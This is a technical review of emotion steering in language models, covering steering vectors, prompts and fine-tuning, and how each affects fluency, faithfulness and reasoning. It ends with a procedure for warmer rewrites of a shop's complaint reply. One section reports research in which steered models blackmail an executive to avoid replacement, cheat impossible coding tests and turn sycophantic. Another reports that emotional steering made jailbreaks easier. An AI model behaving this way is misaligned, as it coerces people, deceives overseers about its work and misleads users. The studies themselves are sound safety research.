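*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) tests this explanation most directly. It trains a second model on natural hidden states and uses it to move steered states back towards natural ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this correction improved the trade-off between expressing the target concept and staying fluent, both as scored by a language model. This suggests that strong steering does harm in other ways besides making certain words too likely. The steering vectors in this test often had to be at least as long as the hidden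 state.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) supports the same idea. Its model keeps only the strongest features at certain layers, so it can discard some of what steering adds by accident. As steering strength increased, the model's fluency fell more slowly than a standard model's, and its peak concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18. However, the two models differ in architecture, so the gap could have another cause. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds the same idea into a formula, but it assumes that capability declines off the manifold, so it can't count as evidence of that decline.

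*A Coin Flip Per Token* tests three safeguards together. After each steering step, the program restores the hidden state's original length and limits its component along the steering vector. It also lowers the scores of words the model has already used. When Gemma-2 2B was steered away from toxic language, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds. The penalty on used words would reduce repetition even if the hidden states were normal, so this result is weaker evidence for the off-manifold explanation than it appears.

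Distance can't fully explain the damage, because steering at the same strength does more damage in some directions than in others. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* steers Llama 3.1 8B along two perpendicular axes, valence and arousal. It finds them by combining the principal components of 27 emotion vectors so that each emotion's position matches the model's own ratings of that emotion. At a strength of 0.20, fewer than 2% of outputs fell outside the model's normal range. At 0.45, the share was 29 to 71% for steering along arousal and 84 to 94% for steering towards negative valence.

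One reason may be that the vector contains more than emotional tone. Steering towards negative valence raised the scores of fragments such as "edException", which ends the names of some software errors, so the negative direction apparently overlaps with computer code as well as unhappy language. At a low strength such fragments remain too unlikely to appear, but every unwanted component grows in proportion to the strength.

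Other side effects come from the way pleasantness and arousal are linked in language. Steering towards pleasantness raised the arousal of the responses by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost as much as the 0.50 from steering towards high arousal. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant text as higher in arousal. Calming a text was harder, since steering towards low arousal reduced it by only 0.16.

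### How a few words take over

Strong steering also narrows the vocabulary. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, most words related to the target become more likely at first and then less likely, as the few words with the largest push overtake them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of strength raises the score of "annoying" by 1 and the score of "outrageous" by 2:

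| Next word after "This delay is" | Strength 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "regrettable" | 40% | 32% | 18% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| "annoying" | 10% | 22% | 34% | 29% | 15% | 6% |
| "outrageous" | 1% | 6% | 25% | 58% | 82% | 93% |

At a steering strength of 2, the model can complain in several ways, but at 5 it writes "outrageous" almost every time. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in real models. When they steered very strongly towards joy, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt.

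Each emotional word then becomes context for the next one. *A Coin Flip Per Token* partly tests this feedback in Gemma-2 2B, using a classifier that scores fear. Steering a random 49% of tokens raised the probability of fear by 0.108. Steering only the first 64 tokens of most texts, which came to 53% of all tokens, raised it by 0.135. This is consistent with a fearful opening carrying over into the unsteered remainder. But the classifier scored whole texts, so it's unclear how much of the fear was in the unsteered part.

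### The signs, from stock phrases to nonsense

The signs of over-steering tend to appear in a rough order. The examples are invented versions of the delivery message.

| Sign | Example | A check that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | "This is outrageous" appears in rewrites of nearly every complaint | Compare rewrites of different sources |
| Repetition | "I am furious, furious, absolutely furious" | Count repeated three-word sequences |
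| Drift | "You people have ruined my whole year" | Fact list |
| Incoherence | "Refund the fury the – – –" | A reader |

This order is inferred from several experiments and is not fixed. Drift can begin while the text still reads clearly, as in the angry account of the 1980s family.

A sample from *A Coin Flip Per Token* combines several of these signs. The unsteered model continued the opening "Keep in mind this" with a programming tutorial. Steered towards fear, it began with a hike, moved on to a bear attack and dying alone, and ended with the ungrammatical "But I don still coming back into the forest every day". The classifier gave this text a 98% probability of fear. The researchers had set the steering strength just below the point where perplexity and repetition rise sharply, so a setting that passes automatic fluency checks can still produce broken sentences.

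Other work confirms that such checks can detect problems late. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards various personas and found breakdowns in coherence that perplexity didn't track. IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions, also missed the early stages. Coherence broke down sooner and more steeply when the model was steered towards an extreme persona than towards a neutral one, which suggests that a furious rewrite needs closer checking than a calm one. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), by contrast, cross-entropy rose as coherence fell when the researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B uniformly towards honesty or compassion. A rise in such a measure is therefore a useful warning, but coherence can also break down while the measure stays stable.

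### E-STEER's tests of valence, arousal and dominance

Steering can worsen a model's reasoning even when the text stays fluent. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* examines this with E-STEER, a method that varies the strength of steering on each of the three emotional scales.

E-STEER uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a hidden state into a longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. The researchers attached one to layer 17 of Qwen3-8B. For each of valence, arousal and dominance, they gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but different emotion labels, selected the 50 features whose activity differed most, and kept those that differed consistently across pairs.

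Each scale $i$ has a setting $\delta_i$ between −10 and 10. The steering direction is the change in the rebuilt hidden state when the chosen features change by that amount:

$$d_i = f_{\text{dec}}(z + \delta_i \hat u_i) - f_{\text{dec}}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, $\hat u_i$ is the direction of the chosen ones, and $f_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the hidden state. The method then scales each direction to the length of the current hidden state and adds the results:

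$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|h\|\,\frac{\delta_i}{\delta_{\max}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 10, setting one scale to 3 adds a vector 30% as long as the hidden state.

As printed, the formula produces the same push for −3 and +3. The rebuilding step is linear, so $d_i$ reverses when $\delta_i$ changes sign, and multiplying by $\delta_i$ reverses it again. The results differ between positive and negative settings, so the experiments presumably applied the sign only once.

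The tests covered logic, code, mathematics and story writing. For the first three, the researchers measured how often the model produced a usable answer (one that a program could extract before the model reached its length limit) and how often it succeeded at the task.

| Scale | Usable answers | Best setting for success | Gain over neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 33.1% more with positive than with negative valence | Positive, but nearer to neutral on harder tasks | 3.4% on average |
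| Arousal | Fewest at −3, more towards both extremes | +3 | 4.7% |
| Dominance | Fewest at +3, more towards both extremes | −6 on easier tasks, about +3 on mathematics | Up to 14.5% |

These percentages appear to be relative changes. For logic, the paper describes an increase from 57.5% to 60.7%, or 3.2 percentage points, as 5.6%.

Success mostly peaked at moderate settings and fell towards the extremes. The number of usable answers followed a different pattern. At a dominance of +3, for example, the model did best on mathematics but produced the fewest usable answers across the tests. Failures to finish and errors in reasoning therefore need to be measured separately.

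How a study counts unfinished answers can reverse its conclusion. Suppose that out of 100 problems, a model finishes 90 at one setting and gets 54 right, while at another it finishes 70 and gets 46 right. The second setting has the higher success rate among finished answers (66% against 60%) but the lower rate across all 100 problems (46% against 54%). The paper's definition of success could mean either rate. The same choice arises when evaluating a rewriting system, and rewrites that run past the length limit should count as failures.

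In story writing, another language model rated the results. Mild settings again scored best: an arousal of −3 for relevance, a dominance of +3 for coherence and a valence of +3 for creativity. Stories with negative valence were 23.3% more concise than those with positive valence, which tended to be redundant. A cheerful rewrite may therefore need a closer check for added material than a gloomy one.

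The researchers also tested whether any steering of this strength would have similar effects. Success on the logic test varied by 34.1% across the valence settings with the original features, compared with 3.4% with randomly chosen features and 6.6% with half the features replaced. The original features therefore have an effect beyond the general damage that steering causes, although the control is limited because it used only one random selection.

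The gains over neutral are less secure, because the researchers picked the best setting after seeing all the results. The paper refers to six settings besides neutral: ±3, ±6 and ±9. Suppose none of them had any real effect, and each was tested on a separate set of 200 logic questions with a true success rate of 57.5%. Each result would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and the best of the six would on average beat the true rate by about 4 points, more than the reported gain of 3.2. Using the same questions for every setting reduces the noise, but the chosen setting still needs to be tested on new questions.

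The advantage of positive over negative valence is better supported. It reappeared on a second group of datasets, with an average difference of 10.0%. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, success on logic rose from 54.5% at neutral to 57.1% at a valence of +3. Extreme settings of valence and dominance often made that model's output unstable.

A setting that works well for one task can be wrong for another. When Qwen3-8B planned and carried out several steps as an agent, the best valence was −3 rather than a positive value. The lesson for rewriting is that an emotion vector can affect whether a model finishes a task and gets it right, even when the task has no emotional content.

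### What standard reasoning tests detect

Most measurements at moderate steering strengths show small losses. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems and on IFEval while the model is steered along arousal.

| Test | Strength −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 38.6% | 38.8% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
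| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.2% | 62.1% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 60.9% |

Every steered score is below the unsteered one, but by less than 2 points. The strengths tested stop at 0.20, well below the 0.45 at which many outputs broke down, so these results don't show how strong steering affects reasoning. The right strength also depends on the model. Two Qwen3 models needed about seven times the strength Llama did for the same change in behaviour, and the larger one produced almost no degenerate output even at 3.0.

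Results for other kinds of vector are similar. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested eleven steering strengths and found that the higher ones only marginally reduced performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. On a test of moral judgement, an emotional vector caused a clearer loss, while a vector related to personal relationships caused hardly any. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strengths of ±1 lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, but large strengths degraded open-ended text.

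Multiple-choice tests are probably too easy to reveal the damage steering does to a rewrite. If steering causes an error at 1% of tokens, a one-token answer is unaffected 99% of the time, but a 100-token rewrite is error-free only 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Steering strong enough to spoil most rewrites can therefore leave MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

The side effects of steering also depend on which tokens are steered. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the comparison methods, with their best settings, failed on MMLU when they steered every token. The model wrote fragments of web addresses instead of answers. The side effects were much smaller when the methods steered only the last token of the prompt. The paper's vectors control which source of information a model relies on, not emotion, but emotional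 rewrites usually require steering many tokens, so they risk the larger side effects.

These tests measure how steering affects the model's own reasoning. In the AURA-QA reading tests, by contrast, the emotion was in the passage and the model was not steered.

### Changes in conduct that a tone score misses

Sofroniew and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an emotion vector can change what a model does. They steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the vectors described earlier and measured steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the hidden states.

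In one simulated workplace, the model reads company emails and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model, which was less likely than the final one to recognise the situation as a test, used the affair for blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" at the same strength raised it to 66%. Steering towards "calm" or away from "desperate" reduced it to 0%.

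Blackmail increased with the strength of the "angry" vector up to about 0.025, then declined. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A test that counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the change to anger disrupting the model's planning.

They also gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this, or cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Across seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% at a "desperate" steering strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. In one task, which required adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast, the model cheated 30% of the time without steering and every time at a strength of +0.05. Yet an example transcript contained no clear sign of desperation for an emotion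 classifier to detect.

Steering away from "calm" was easier to notice. The model cheated just as often on that task, but it wrote outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", and such signs increased with steering strength. Whether a reader can see the emotion therefore depends on both the vector and its effect on the model's behaviour.

A system that only rewrites text has no opportunity to blackmail anyone, but it can still flatter. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with people when it shouldn't. Steering against them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely offered ordinary explanations. At a "loving" strength of 0.1, it encouraged the belief and called it a gift. A loving rewrite of critical feedback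 could also lose the criticism.

*Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* also measured sycophancy, as the share of multiple-choice opinion questions on which Llama chose the answer the user favoured. On one set of political questions, this share was 78% without steering, 84% with arousal raised by 0.30 and 61% with it lowered by the same amount. Lowering valence reduced the share to 47%. If most of those questions have two options, 47% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have started ignoring the question rather than become more independent.

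The two studies disagree on how a calm tone affects sycophancy. Calm combines low arousal with positive valence. The "calm" vector raised sycophancy in Claude, while lower arousal reduced it in Llama. The studies used different models and different tests, with Claude writing free responses and Llama choosing from fixed options. An emotion's name is not enough to predict how it will affect a model's honesty.

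The paper on Llama traces the effect to individual words. Words that typically open an agreement or a refusal have emotional associations, so steering also changes how likely the model is to use them. The first word then determines whether the rest of the answer agrees or refuses. Steering can therefore change how often a model refuses requests, including harmless ones. Anyone who deploys a steered model should repeat its safety tests at the steering strength they intend to use.

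Steering can also shift the political opinions a model expresses. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave steered models a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. In Mistral-7B, vectors for pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for unpleasant emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions, so an audit of the ranking alone would have missed these shifts. Two other models gave fixed answers to about nine in ten questions, which left little room for an effect.

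Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, studied choices by Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. In one question, the model chose between a certain $5 and a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. The unsteered model nearly always chose whichever option was worth more on average. A fear vector made it more cautious, though its choices still depended on the expected winnings. Sadness made it more willing to accept unknown odds.

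Tak and colleagues also tested whether the model's preferences were consistent, for example whether it preferred A to C if it preferred A to B and B to C. Consistency fell modestly as the emotional steering got stronger. The vectors gave the model's written reasoning an emotional tone, so in this case someone who read it would have had some warning. Someone who saw only the final choice could not have identified the cause.

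### Training a model to be warm

Fine-tuning for a friendly tone can cause similar problems without a steering vector. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and language models and had each answer rewritten more warmly, with the aim of keeping its content. They trained five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, on these rewrites, then asked the models factual questions.

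| Test | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General trivia | 4.9 points |

After controlling for the model and test, the average increase was 7.43 points. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the abstract must come from particular models or conditions, since no test had an average increase that large.

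The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Testing only with questions that lack such personal details would underestimate the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in error rate only to 6.99 points. Scores on MMLU and a school mathematics test barely changed, except for an 8.6-point drop on MMLU in the small Llama model, so most of the models had not become less capable overall. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged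 from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors.

The warm rewrites may still have been less faithful than the cold ones. If they softened corrections or left out unwelcome facts, models trained on them would have learned to do the same, while models trained on the cold rewrites would not. This is another reason for anyone training a model on emotional rewrites to check each pair against a fact list.

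The result shows that training a model to change its tone can alter its behaviour on unrelated questions. It concerns answers to questions, so it doesn't establish that a warm rewrite of a correct text will contain more errors. The title of the study's first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), made a stronger claim than the title of the published version, which says that warmth "can reduce accuracy". Asking a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, according to a report on the first version by the news site The Decoder.

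## Choosing between an instruction, a vector and a trained module

For most rewrites, it makes sense to try a plain instruction first, then one with examples. In the broadest comparison of methods, instructions with examples produced the target emotion most reliably, and they work with any model that accepts text. Vectors may allow finer control of intensity, but they require access to the model's weights, and strong vectors have introduced false statements into summaries. Training a module is worth the effort only for a large volume of similar rewrites.

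### PsySET's comparison of methods

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* introduces PsySET, a benchmark that compares instructions, vectors and fine-tuning in four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The models wrote free responses rather than rewrites. They described how they felt, made up memories and continued ambiguous situations, such as receiving a text from an unknown number late at night. A version of GPT-4o then labelled each response with one emotion.

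These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. The examples were five statements typical of the emotion, such as "You feel like yelling" for anger.

| Method | Responses labelled with the target emotion | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Coherence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Instruction | 74.6% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | 84.6% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| The same, asking for "intense" emotion | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
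| Vector at two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 5 | 74.5% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at every layer, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at every layer, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional texts | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The methods used different datasets, which don't all cover the same emotions, so small differences between rows mean little. But a vector at two layers needed a strength of 5 to match the plain instruction, and it produced less coherent text. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, found a wider gap in coherence, rating the instruction 4.0 and the vector 2.5 when both had a success rate of about 73%.

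That judge also scored the other three models. Instructions with examples succeeded 87 to 94% of the time in all three, but coherence fell well below the unsteered level. In Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning was arguably the best compromise, with a success rate of 82% and a coherence of 3.6. The plain instruction had a success rate of 61% and a coherence of 3.8, while the instruction with examples had 91% and 2.8.

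A vector takes more work to set up than these figures suggest, because the layers and strength have to be chosen for each model. The best pair of layers was about 40% of the way through Llama 3.1 70B, halfway through Gemma and 70% of the way through Qwen. The strengths tested at those layers ranged from 3 to 9 in Llama and from 1,000 to 1,800 in Gemma. Collecting data is easier, since about 100 texts per class were enough for a good vector.

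Reichman and colleagues did not compare their trained steering module with an instruction to write emotionally, and PsySET did not test a module of this kind. There is therefore no evidence yet that such a module produces better rewrites than a well-written prompt.

### Asking for a little emotion

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* concludes that instructions give only limited control of intensity. Part of the evidence comes from prompts that asked Llama 3.1 8B for different amounts of emotion. The table shows how often the responses received the target label.

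| Amount requested | Instruction | With examples | With examples, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 59.6% | 76.6% | 24.4% |
| Little | 63.5% | 80.7% | 66.0% |
| Not specified | 73.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| High | 77.7% | 88.1% | 85.5% |
| Very high | 79.9% | 86.9% | 86.1% |

Like a classifier's probability, these rates don't measure intensity, so the fact that they level off doesn't show that the texts stopped getting angrier.

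The low end of the table is more informative because a change in wording there lowered the rate from 76.6% to 24.4%. The first prompt told the model to pretend to be a human "experiencing very little anger", and the second asked for "the language and tone of someone feeling very little anger". "Very little anger" can mean mild anger or practically none, so either rate could reflect a reasonable reading of the request. A prompt that asked for "slightly annoyed" would be clearer.

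The examples also worked against requests for mild emotion. The prompts for anger used the same statements at every level, including one about hands curling into fists. At the "very little" level, adding them raised the rate from 59.6% to 76.6%. Mild examples are therefore a better choice for a mild rewrite.

In a better test of intensity, five people, all authors of the paper, judged which of two responses expressed more emotion. They ranked different strengths of a vector more consistently than different levels of an instruction. However, the vector strengths may have been easier to tell apart. The lowest was 2, and at that strength the narrator of one "sad" sample is glad to be waking up. The instruction levels were low, high and very high emotion, and high and very high are close together.

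Asking for a numerical level doesn't solve the problem. *GenCtrl* (2026) tested models on requests for text at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. Even a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. If the requests are spread evenly over the scale, a model that ignored them and always wrote at 0.5 would have the same average error. Higher requests may still have produced more formal text, but the requested number can't be taken literally. For two of the smaller models, five examples at the start helped more than several rounds of feedback.

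In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), prompts gave reasonable control over the degree of one quality, but control often dropped sharply when the prompt specified two. A request for a reply that is "quite warm but very firm" could have the same problem.

Classifier-free guidance adjusts the strength of the instruction itself. It computes the next-word probabilities with and without the instruction, then mixes them with the formula that Dathathri and colleagues used for altered and original probabilities. Here the weight, $\gamma$, can also be above 1, which exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose the odds of "unacceptable" against "regrettable" are 1 to 4 without the instruction to sound angry and 1 to 1 with it. A $\gamma$ of 0.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, and a $\gamma$ of 2 gives 4 to 1. If the instruction doesn't change the odds of the correct date against a wrong one, no value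 of $\gamma$ will change them either, whereas an emotion vector might. But the method roughly doubles the computation and requires access to the probabilities. *DIAL* (2026) describes prompting as unreliable for fine control and trains a model to offer numerical levels more efficiently.

In related work, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built sliders that adjust next-word probabilities (*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*). In a 12-person study, participants came closer to their intended style with the sliders than with written prompts alone.

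These experiments don't show how well current commercial models follow a request such as "slightly annoyed" while staying faithful to the source text. PsySET's largest model has 70 billion parameters, and it wasn't asked to rewrite texts. A simple test for a particular model would be to request "slightly", "fairly" and "very" annoyed versions of 20 texts, then ask readers to rank each set by intensity without seeing the labels. Random guessing would rank a set correctly one time in six.

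### Side effects on truthfulness and safety

PsySET shows that an instruction is not necessarily safer than a vector. It tested Llama 3.1 8B with TrustLLM, an existing collection of tests for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.

Steering with either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct a false statement in a question. When asked about the company that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak founded under the name Google, the model steered toward anger rejected the premise but then made up a founder called Larry Mullen. Joy made it easier to get the model to answer forbidden requests, with instructions as well as vectors, and worsened results on several tests of bias. Anger increased toxic language but slightly improved the protection of private information, perhaps because the model gave shorter answers and refused more often.

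Some of the measured harm may come from the scoring. The automatic judges sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because it was so emotional, and scripts that accepted only "yes" or "no" couldn't process answers that also contained an emotional outburst.

A tool that only rewrites finished replies has fewer chances to make these mistakes than one that answers customers directly. For example, a model made to sound cheerful that drafts its own answers might agree with a customer who wrongly claims that the shop promised a full refund.

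### Steering summaries that must match a source

Summarising is closer to rewriting than free-form answering is, because a summary, like a rewrite, has a source it can contradict. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025, published in a conference volume in 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

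The sentiment vector came from 100 pairs of sentences, each pair containing a positive and a negative sentence on the same topic. The competing instruction was to write a summary that emphasised either positive outcomes or negative consequences. The table shows the average sentiment of news summaries by Llama 3.2 1B, from −1 for very negative to 1 for very positive. The average was −0.08 without either method.

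| Method | Towards negative | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

In this small model, an instruction had about the same effect as a vector at strength 1, and doubling the vector's strength made its effect much larger than the instruction's. In larger models, the two methods were about equally effective, because instructions gained more from model size. Instructions hardly affected the automatic quality scores.

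The cost of the stronger vectors appears in the facts. A language model rated how faithful 250 summaries were to their sources, from 0 to 1, at each strength:

| Size of the strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Negative direction | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The steered property was probably readability, since the simplicity of the summaries changed with the steering strength. For sentiment, people read 25 news summaries per setting and counted the statements that contradicted the source. Llama 3.2 1B made 4 errors without steering, 10 at a strength of −1.5 and 9 at +1.5. Llama 3.1 8B made 1, 3 and 4 in the same settings. Both models made more errors with steering than without it, but the counts are too small to measure the increase precisely.

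In the 8B model, the automatic scores for sentiment steering stayed stable up to a strength of 1.5, although contradictions had already increased by then. These scores measure similarity to a reference summary, and someone who relied on them would have judged 1.5 safe.

The errors tend to fit the requested mood. In an unsteered summary of one article, people criticise the airline Finnair on social media over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. When steered towards positive sentiment, the 1B model generated the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Braun and colleagues found that sentiment steering caused more of these invented claims than readability steering, which mostly changes wording.

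Nobody counted contradictions in the summaries produced by instructions, so the evidence that instructions are more faithful comes from automatic scores. A model can also legitimately make a summary more positive by selecting the good news, while a rewrite that left out the bad news would be unfaithful.

### Combining an instruction with a vector

Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining an instruction with a vector. In Gemma 3 12B, a matching instruction and a vector strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in the requested direction. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. They consider the combination the best balance between control and quality at moderate strengths. At strengths above 1, it sometimes reduced quality more than the vector alone did.

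The vector's contribution at 0.5 is less clear. In the combined test, the unsteered summaries had a neutral instruction, so the step from 0 to 0.5 added both the vector and the emotional instruction. Much of the shift may have come from the instruction. Comparing strengths of 0 and 0.5 with the same emotional instruction would show how much the vector adds. The hand count of contradictions didn't include the combination, though a lower strength should produce fewer contradictions.

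Another way to limit damage is to steer fewer tokens. Braun and colleagues switched the vector off whenever the text already matched the target well enough, which reduced the loss of quality but usually weakened the effect. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, instead limited how many tokens the vector could affect. When they steered continuations towards fear or sadness, they got 89 to 92% of the full effect by steering about half the tokens.

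The method selects the tokens whose hidden states least match the target emotion. This could be a problem in a rewrite because dates and amounts are usually among the least emotional words, so the method might apply the strongest steering to the words where an error matters most.

### Why comparisons disagree

Eshraghi and colleagues also found that selective steering beat a carefully refined prompt, except when they allowed very few steered tokens. PsySET's results favor prompting. One likely reason for the difference is that Eshraghi and colleagues used base models, which usually means models not trained to follow instructions, and this puts a prompt at a disadvantage. They also measured the change in a classifier's score, not whether a text kept its facts.

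The choice also depends on the kind of behavior being steered. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, vectors scored 51.4 and the prompted model scored 89.1. Warmth is more like a trait than an identity, so a vector may work well for it, but a reply to a complaint also needs specific information.

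Detailed requests seem harder still. In examples from *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering methods handled broad concepts well, but when the request also specified how to express the concept, the output tended either to miss the style or to lose fluency and stop following the instruction. A vector for "warm" therefore can't replace an instruction to be warm, brief and clear about a refusal.

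The options compare as follows for someone producing rewrites:

| Option | Control of intensity | Evidence on facts | Preparation | Extra computing per rewrite | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Rough | Good automatic scores, few hand checks | Write a prompt | Almost none | Any model |
| Instruction with examples | Rough, influenced by the examples | Little | A few checked pairs | A longer prompt | Any model |
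| Vector | Adjustable, different for each model | More contradictions at high strength | About 100 texts per class, then a search for layers and strength | Almost none | Weights |
| Trained module | None without further training | Three printed rewrites | Training data and a module per emotion | Small | Weights |
| Instruction and vector | Adjustable | No hand count | The same as for a vector | Almost none | Weights |

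Searching for layers and a strength also multiplies the number of fact checks. Trying three pairs of layers at five strengths on 20 source texts produces 300 rewrites to check against their lists of facts.

### A decision order

A sensible approach is to start with the simplest method and stop as soon as the rewrites pass:

1. List the facts the rewrite must keep, and decide what it may add. An apology might be welcome, but a new promise would not be.
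2. Give a plain instruction that names the tone, its degree and the facts. Generate several versions, discard any that fail the fact check, and choose the best tone from the rest.
3. If the tone is wrong, add three to five pairs of source texts and good rewrites. Use pairs with the intended intensity, and check their facts first.
4. If the instruction still can't produce the right degree of emotion, and the model's weights are available, add a weak vector. Keep the instruction, and choose the strength separately for each emotion, as the ratings collected by Diallo and colleagues suggest.
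5. Consider training only when there will be many similar rewrites and enough checked pairs to learn from.

A shop employee has drafted this reply to a complaint about a late delivery: "We refunded the £12 delivery fee on 10 March. Your order will arrive on 14 March. We cannot refund the order itself." The manager wants it to sound warmer without changing any of the three facts.

The refusal is the fact most at risk, because softening it is an easy way to sound kinder. These invented phrases show what a check should accept and reject:

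| Fact | Acceptable | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| The shop has refunded £12 | "We refunded your £12 delivery fee on 10 March" | "Your £12 is on its way back to you" |
| The order will arrive on 14 March | "Your order will be with you on 14 March" | "We're doing all we can to get it to you by 14 March" |
| The shop won't refund the order | "I'm sorry that we can't refund the order itself" | "We'd love to help with the rest of your refund" |

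The instruction could be: "Make this reply slightly warmer. Keep all three facts, including the refusal. Do not add promises, reasons or offers." Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of keeping the facts and getting the tone right. If the attempts were independent, five would give a 99% chance of at least one good reply. In practice, the same mistakes tend to recur across attempts, so the true chance is lower.

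If the replies sound stiff, the shop can next add examples of warm replies that also contain a clear refusal. If the model keeps weakening the refusal, the shop can leave the three factual sentences as they are and ask the model to write only a new opening and closing. Someone must still check that the new sentences don't hint at a refund.

A shop that sends a few dozen replies a week has no reason to go beyond an instruction. A shop that sends thousands, on a model it runs itself, might try a weak warmth vector if readers can't tell its "slightly warm" replies from its "very warm" ones. Fine-tuning for warmth should come last, because Ibrahim and colleagues found factual errors in models trained that way. With thousands of replies a week, software can check the dates and the £12, but a person should still read a sample of the refusals.
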